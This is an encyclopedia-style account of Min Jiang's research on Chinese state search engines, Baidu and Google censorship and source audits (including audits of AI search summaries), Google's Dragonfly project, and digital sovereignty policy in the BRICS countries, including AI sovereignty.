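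The second reading comes from the philosopher Louis Althusser, who used "ideological state apparatus" for institutions such as schools and the media that spread the ideas of a ruling order, while the police and army enforce that order. A search engine can spread those ideas by selecting and ordering what people read. The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can't tell when a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is. Foucault made it a model of modern surveillance, and a state-run search engine could similarly monitor people by recording what they want to know.

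These three readings are compatible, but they all describe what Jike could have done with many users, which it never had. The panopticon reading has another problem, because a panopticon works only on people who know that someone may be watching. In *Will China's new national search engine, ChinaSo, fare better* (2015), a follow-up for the Oxford Internet Institute, Jiang and Okamoto wrote that users seemed either unaware of search engines' surveillance capacities or unconcerned about them. Recording such users' searches would be ordinary surveillance, without the self-discipline Foucault had in mind. Real-name registration fits the model better because users know about it.

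Jiang and Okamoto blamed Jike's failure on inferior technology, poor management, financial trouble and users' indifference. In the interview, Jiang said the authorities had probably underestimated how hard it is to build a commercially viable search engine. Although the government could force Baidu to filter its results, it could not get many people to choose Jike while Baidu was available. This limit to state power is easy to miss in studies of censorship.

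Jiang thought the state had wanted both security and profit. She also said the Arab Spring and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had heightened the state's concern. The disclosures came too late to explain Jike's creation, though they may help explain why the state did not give up.

In March 2014 Jike merged with Panguso to form ChinaSo, with backing from the *People's Daily*, Xinhua and China Central Television. By February 2015 Alexa ranked ChinaSo the 225th most visited site in China and Baidu the first. Jike had ranked 376th in May 2013.

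Jiang and Okamoto searched for "New York Times", whose website China blocks. The first page of results had encyclopedia entries about the newspaper, its share price and stories about it from official media, but no link to the newspaper's website. An accessibility test would have missed this omission, because it checks only the links that an engine displays. The researchers also noticed that ChinaSo's list of "top search topics" featured the government's anti-corruption campaign. They suspected that the editors had chosen the topics to direct users' attention, but could not rule out that the list reflected what people were searching for.

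### Later audits

Jiang's comparisons date from 2010 to 2012 and relied on searches from mainland China. Searching from there was essential for testing the Great Firewall, but it matters less for testing Baidu's own filtering. Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023) reported that, among the platforms it tested, only Microsoft's Bing limited its censorship to users in mainland China. The others, including Baidu, censored results for everyone.

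Criticism of Baidu for favouring its own services grew after Jiang's studies. Caixin Global's *Baidu Accused of Giving Self-Serving Search Results in Viral Post* (2019) describes searches that Fang Kecheng, a former journalist, ran in January 2019 on news topics such as Brexit. He found that more than half of the first page of results came from Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform. Baidu replied that less than 10 per cent of its results linked to Baijiahao. Both figures could be correct, because Fang searched for a few news topics and Baidu was describing all its results.

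Baidu and Google now place AI-written summaries above many of their search results. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, translated 500 real search queries into Chinese and submitted them to both engines from Milan. They measured how concentrated the sources were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every site appears equally often and approaches 1 when a few sites account for nearly all appearances. The coefficient was 0.895 for Baidu and 0.500 for Google in Chinese. A single Baidu site accounted for 27.1 per cent of Baidu's source appearances, while the top site on Google accounted for 6.6 per cent. They counted Baidu's services as separate sites, so the company's total share was larger.

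The two engines' summaries had 103 of 3,183 source sites in common, or 3.2 per cent. This is not directly comparable with Jiang's 6.8 per cent, because she counted individual links for each search, whereas Li, Guan and colleagues pooled all the sites. Overlap was also low within a single company, as Google's Chinese and English summaries shared 3.4 per cent of their sites.

The answers were often alike even though their sources differed. The median similarity in meaning between Baidu and Google in Chinese was 0.813, on a standard measure where 1 is the maximum. This suggests that different results do not always amount to different social realities. But most of the queries were general knowledge questions, on which sources have little reason to disagree. Queries about contested news events would be a fairer test of Jiang's claim.

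Zha and Chang, who build directly on Jiang's work, compared AI summaries for 120 health queries across 12 countries in May 2026. Baidu's summaries most often cited Bohe, an independent medical site, followed by Baidu's own encyclopedia and other Baidu services. In the United States, Google's summaries most often cited YouTube, which Google's parent company owns. These findings raise concerns about self-preference at both companies and make Google look less like the neutral comparison it seemed to be in 2010.

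Their results also help separate the causes of parochialism. When they put the same questions to Google in Japanese instead of English, the share of Japanese sources rose from 16.6 to 57.5 per cent. Japan has no Great Firewall, so language alone can keep users largely on domestic content. English queries can instead return too little domestic content. Only 2.3 per cent of the sources for searches from India were Indian, and only 0.2 per cent of those for searches from Nigeria were Nigerian.

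Missing results don't always indicate political censorship. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (Liu, Pinoli and colleagues, 2024) examined the suggestions that appear as a user types. Google offered none for any of seven groups defined by sexual orientation, while Baidu offered none for two. The researchers attributed the difference to Google's more cautious moderation, and thought Baidu's other gaps mostly involved groups unfamiliar to Chinese users.

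### Google's plan to return

In 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was developing a censored search app for China, code-named Dragonfly. Jiang wrote about the app that September in "Google's China problem", an essay for the University of Nottingham's online magazine *Asia Dialogue*, which was running a series on internet sovereignty.

In Jiang's 2010 data, the Great Firewall blocked 299 of Google's 3,160 links. To return to China, Google would have had to remove such pages itself, as Baidu did. Users would have found fewer broken links, but they would also have lost that sign that pages were missing. According to Quartz's *An obituary for Baidu argues China's vast internet has no search engine*, some Chinese users still supported Google's plan to return, and many said a censored Google would be better than Baidu.

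Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress in December 2018 that the company had no current plans to launch a search service in China, according to Global Voices' *What do Chinese internet users think of Google's 'Dragonfly' project?* (2018). Gallagher (2018), *Google China Censored Search Coverage*, is the Intercept reporter's list of his own coverage. According to one headline from that December, Dragonfly had "effectively ended", but according to another from March 2019, employees had found that work on it was continuing.

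Bing, which operated in China, gives some idea of how a foreign search engine behaves under Chinese regulations. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found more than 60,000 censorship rules across eight Chinese search services. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results.

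## Digital sovereignty, media ownership and AI since 2019

Since 2019, Jiang has also studied what a country gives up by depending on foreign technology. This is the reverse of Google's dilemma in China, which was whether to accept another country's rules. The question applies to China, Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa, and in pursuing it she has moved from censorship to payment systems, undersea cables and AI.

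### CyberBRICS and Chinese cybersecurity law

In 2018 Luca Belli, of FGV Law School in Rio de Janeiro, started the CyberBRICS project to study digital policy in the five BRICS countries. Jiang was its China fellow from May to November 2019 and has been a visiting professor there since. According to Jiang and Belli's *Acknowledgments*, the questions about sovereignty she had raised in 2010 had become entangled with cybersecurity by the time the two planned a book together.

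She wrote two chapters for the project's book *CyberBRICS* (2021), which Belli edited. One surveys Chinese policy on personal data, consumer protection, cybercrime, threats to public order and cyberdefence. The other answers 95 legal questions about the same five areas, according to her annotated list for UNC Charlotte. Public order is one of the five areas because Chinese cybersecurity law also serves censorship. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017, for example, protects networks from attack but also requires real-name registration.

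Jiang argues in the survey chapter that China is "both cyber-ambitious and cyber-vulnerable". *Digital Sovereignty from the BRICS*, the concluding chapter of Belli and Jiang's later book (2024), contains good evidence for both claims. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But Edward Snowden's disclosures showed how exposed China was while it relied on American technology, and the US government later barred American companies from supplying parts to the Chinese manufacturers ZTE and Huawei.

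Most digital powers are both ambitious and vulnerable, including the United States, which depends on chip factories in Taiwan. Jiang's phrase therefore does little to distinguish China from other digital powers, but it is a useful corrective to accounts that treat China only as a threat. She called for strategies of peace and cooperation. Her description suggests why these are hard to achieve, since a country that feels vulnerable will build up its cyber capabilities and make its rivals feel vulnerable too.

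In a 2020 article, Jiang wrote about the social credit system, through which Chinese authorities aim to rate people, companies and government agencies and to reward or punish them. She traced the idea to imperial personnel archives, to the files the state keeps on individuals (*dang'an*) and to "morality files". This history suggests that the system is not simply a product of new technology, though it doesn't show that the system's designers had the earlier files in mind.

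### Seven versions of digital sovereignty

Jiang and Belli then edited *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries*, which Cambridge University Press published online on 31 December 2024 and in print in 2025. In the introduction, Jiang and Belli (2024), in *Contesting Digital Sovereignty*, define digital sovereignty as using "agency, power, and control" to decide how digital technology develops. The definition covers infrastructure, data, services and protocols (the technical rules that let machines communicate). They don't reserve it for states. Stéphane Couture and Sophie Toupin had identified five perspectives on the subject in 2019. Jiang and Belli revised that list and added technology companies and bodies such as the European Union, which gave them seven:

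| Version | Who has the power, or should have it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | National governments | Russia's Sovereign Internet Law of 2019 |
| Supranational | Groups of states acting together | The EU's data protection regulation |
| Network | Users and technical bodies, free of state control | John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration of cyberspace's independence |
| Corporate | Large technology companies | Terms of service that a platform sets alone |
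| Personal | Individuals | A professor's lawsuit over facial recognition at a Hangzhou wildlife park |
| Postcolonial | Indigenous peoples and former colonies | India's rejection of Facebook's free but limited internet service |
| Commons | Communities and volunteers | Locally built networks in Brazil, India and South Africa |

This differs considerably from 2010, when Jiang wrote about sovereignty as a doctrine of the Chinese state. It also helps explain the puzzling end of her 2013 essay, where she said that internet sovereignty was ultimately about users' rights. The introduction questions the value of sovereignty if citizens have no autonomy, choice or freedom.

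One problem with the wide definition is that several of the seven holders lack the final authority that sovereignty usually implies. The professor in Hangzhou had a right, but he needed the state to enforce it, through a court that ordered the park to delete his data and pay him $158. The list also mixes different kinds of thing. "Corporate" identifies who holds power, "postcolonial" gives a reason for wanting it, and "network" is largely an argument against state sovereignty.

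Jiang and Belli also count Brazil's and India's instant payment systems as exercises of digital sovereignty, while acknowledging that neither country labels them that way. It is hard to think of a digital policy that this definition would exclude, so readers can infer little about a government's motives from the label alone.

The definition is most useful for distinguishing a state's gains from its people's. Data localisation, for instance, requires companies to store data inside the country. According to the introduction, in India this may only move power from foreign companies to a domestic elite. Someone who treated the state as the only possible sovereign would probably count the change as a success.

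### What the BRICS countries have tried

In the conclusion, Belli and Jiang argue that digital sovereignty strengthens self-determination (the freedom to choose one's own economic, social and cultural development), cybersecurity and control. Those who can't understand, develop or command the technology they use become "digital subjects" of those who can. They draw on the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to shape the setting in which others act. They compare this power to designing a labyrinth, because whoever places the walls and doors controls where people can go without giving orders.

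Payment systems are their clearest example. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American sanctions left millions of Russian customers without Visa and Mastercard services, and Russia's central bank set up a national card system called Mir. In June 2020 Brazil's central bank suspended WhatsApp's new payment service, citing competition and privacy. Months later the bank introduced its own system, Pix, which gained more than 100 million users within two years. The danger of a cut-off was real in Russia, but the Brazilian case is more ambiguous because the central bank was regulating a competitor to Pix, which it was about to launch.

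Brazil also shows how inconsistent such policies can be. After Snowden revealed that the United States had spied on President Dilma Rousseff, Brazil backed EllaLink, an undersea cable to Portugal that opened in 2021 and avoids the usual route through Miami. But American law lets intelligence agencies obtain data that American platforms store, whichever cable carried it. Shortly after denouncing the surveillance, Rousseff promoted a Facebook scheme for "zero rating", in which using certain apps does not count against a customer's data allowance. Belli and Jiang cite research finding that 85 per cent of Brazilian mobile users had prepaid plans with limited data and zero-rated social networks, typically WhatsApp and Facebook. Many could use little else by the end of the month.

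India banned zero rating in 2016. Belli and Jiang credit the ban, together with a programme to expand connectivity, with opening the way for Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator whose low prices helped cut the cost of a gigabyte by almost 95 per cent. The number of Indians online doubled in under five years. Other causes probably mattered too, since Jio's parent group could afford to undercut its rivals. Facebook and Google both bought stakes in Jio's parent company in 2020, so the policy did not keep American companies out.

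Jiang compared China, India and South Africa in "Models of State Digital Sovereignty from the Global South" (2024), one of the ten most cited articles of its year in *Policy & Internet*. The subtitle calls their experiences "diverging", and the book's account of the same countries supports this. China blocked many American platforms and built the only digital industry that rivals Silicon Valley's. India has built public software for identity, payments and data exchange that private companies can use to offer services. South Africa uses Chinese equipment and American platforms, and looks to European law as a model for its own. Few countries have a market large enough to copy China. Jiang and Belli observe that many are increasingly in South Africa's position, which may make it the most instructive of the three for the rest of the Global South.

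The three benefits in the conclusion can conflict. The Chinese state requires companies to keep "backdoors" that give officials access to users' data. According to the introduction, these weaken encryption, so the state gains control at the expense of security. Russia's surveillance system, SORM, similarly helps the state watch its citizens and limits their self-determination. Sovereignty can therefore serve all three aims only when it is clear whose security and self-determination are at stake.

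Belli and Jiang end by describing three ways to organise digital sovereignty. A country or community can isolate itself almost completely, as Russia has prepared to do. All countries could share a global digital commons under common rules, which Belli and Jiang consider ideal but unlikely. Or groups of countries could adopt compatible laws and technology, and limit exchanges with other groups to areas where they agree. Belli and Jiang think the third option is realistic and especially promising for BRICS.

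The record of BRICS cooperation gives limited support for that hope. The five countries set up a working group on security and in 2021 called for a legal framework, but they had few binding agreements on data or e-commerce when the book appeared. India banned 59 Chinese apps after a border clash with China, and later banned 54 more. Belli and Jiang also reason that the five countries hold 42 per cent of the world's personal data because they have 42 per cent of its people. This assumes everyone produces the same amount of data, and that five governments with conflicting interests could use it together.

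### The case for an open internet

Jiang and Belli summarise "Against Sovereignty in Cyberspace", a 2019 essay by Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech. Mueller rejects sovereignty over cyberspace altogether and regards cyberspace as a global commons without territory. He gives priority to interoperability, meaning that any network can exchange data with any other. He wants cyberspace to be governed by non-state bodies such as ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses.

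Two worries support this position. The first is that the internet may break into national networks if each state imposes its own technical and legal requirements. The second is repression. In *Splintered Speech*, the free-expression organisation PEN America warns that authoritarian leaders have invoked sovereignty to entrench state power in ways that violate freedom of expression and privacy.

In response to Mueller, the editors argue that the supposedly borderless internet is unequal and already serves powerful states, above all the United States, whose companies collect data worldwide and whose intelligence agencies can access that data. They argue that a government that renounced sovereignty would leave this inequality in place. They also object to a simple contrast between democracies and authoritarian states, since both conduct surveillance, but they accept that BRICS governments often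 use online safety and cybersecurity as pretexts for surveillance and censorship.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the existing internet is neutral, but less so to Mueller, because someone who opposes state power over cyberspace can oppose American surveillance for the same reason. A principle is not shown to be wrong just because powerful states break it. The editors still have a practical point, since a weak state gains little from restraint if strong states do not exercise it.

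Belli and Jiang propose blocs that exchange information only where they agree, which would still divide the internet, though into fewer pieces than national networks would. They nevertheless describe sovereignty and openness as "mutually reinforcing". India's ban on zero rating fits that description, because it stopped companies from steering poor users towards a few apps, but Russia's preparations to disconnect its national network do not. Whether the two aims support each other depends on the policy. Chander and Sun (2021) take a similar view in *Sovereignty 2.0*, that digital sovereignty is both necessary to democratic government and a danger to it.

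The Internet Governance Project's *Digital Sovereignty and the Open Internet* (2025) announced an April 2025 online debate on the question, with Jiang, Mueller and Anupam Chander on the programme.

### Who owns the media, and who regulates the platforms

In a 2018 editorial, Jiang and King-wa Fu argued that a few domestic "national champions" dominated Chinese social media and big data. They described the companies' relationship with the state as largely symbiotic despite some friction, increasing the companies' profits and the state's power.

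Jiang has since studied such dominance through the Global Media and Internet Concentration Project, a seven-year programme covering more than 30 countries. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council funds the project with C$2.5 million. According to UNC Charlotte, Jiang leads the China team and sits on its executive steering committee. In 2024 she, Han and J. Zhang published a 66-page report on 25 media and internet sectors in mainland China from 2019 to 2021. Jiang describes it in her publication list as the first independent study of the subject on that scale.

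Media concentration is the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four companies scores 2,500. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A Beijing business school's magazine once reported that Baidu had 86.8 per cent of Chinese searches, a share that would add more than 7,500 points by itself.

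Market shares alone can't show who controls what people see in China. The index treats each company as independent, but the state owns all the broadcasters and the main telecommunications operators, so a sector with several state-owned companies could look competitive while having one ultimate owner. A private platform can have a huge market share and still take orders from regulators.

The relationship that Jiang and Fu described came under strain soon after their editorial. In November 2020 Chinese authorities halted the share offering of Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba. The following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites. Jiang presented a paper on this change of policy in Lyon in 2023. It became "From Laissez Faire to Regulatory Winter?", an article co-written with Xiaofei Han. In 2026 UNC Charlotte announced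 its publication in the *International Communication Gazette*.

Han and Jiang treat the regulation of Chinese platforms as a matter of antitrust, industrial policy and geopolitics combined. Each gives a government a different reason to act against the same company. Antitrust law is meant to protect competition, so if it worked, merchants would be free to use other platforms. Industrial policy might push a company to invest in technology the state wants, while rivalry with the United States could lead officials to restrict foreign share listings or to go easier on companies they need. A large fine is consistent with all three motives, so the size of the penalties is poor evidence of what regulators were trying to achieve.

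### AI sovereignty

Jiang's next planned project is on AI sovereignty, a country's capacity to build, run and regulate AI on its own terms. Since 2023 she has belonged to a task force on data governance and sovereign AI at New America, a Washington think tank. In 2025 she became a non-resident scholar there, with a brief to write and organise events on China and the Global South, according to UNC Charlotte's *Jiang Joins DC-Based Tech Policy Think Tank* (2025). New America published her essay "Automated Authority: AI Algorithms" that May.

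In April 2024 Jiang helped draft the final document of NETmundial+10, a meeting in São Paulo on digital governance. The original NETmundial was held there in 2014, after Snowden's disclosures. Both followed the multistakeholder model, in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments. This model is closer to the approach Mueller prefers than to the Chinese government's.

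Jiang has also spoken publicly about AI. Deutsche Welle interviewed her in January 2025 about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose app had just helped cut the American chipmaker Nvidia's market value by half a trillion dollars. That October she was due to speak on governing data and AI at a United Nations Development Programme conference in Oslo, according to UNC Charlotte. UNC Charlotte's *Jiang Invited to Speak at World Affairs Council of Charlotte* gives her subject there in April 2026 as the "US-China AI Race". She is also editing a book, *US-China Power Play*, with H. Li for Michigan State University Press.

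In the conclusion to the BRICS book, Belli and Jiang argue that when an industry automates its work with software it does not own, its costs may fall, but they expect the software's owner to gain most in the long run. Users give the owner fees, personal data or both. The data can then help train better AI, which makes the users still more dependent. Belli and Jiang reason from incentives and do not measure how the gains are divided.

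DeepSeek complicates the argument because it released models that anyone could download. A country that runs such a model on its own computers pays the developer no fee and does not have to send it any data. But the country still depends on someone else to train the next version, and probably on foreign chips.

Belli and Jiang also write that a country can be truly sovereign only if its people know how to develop and use digital technology, and they cite China's decision to teach coding in schools. Skills are clearly necessary, but American export controls on advanced chips have held back China's AI companies despite the country's many skilled engineers. Brookings (2026) points out that no country can separate entirely from the international research, supply chains and data on which AI relies. If so, isolation is an even less practical route to AI sovereignty than to sovereignty over a national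 network, and most governments will have to decide which forms of dependence they can accept.
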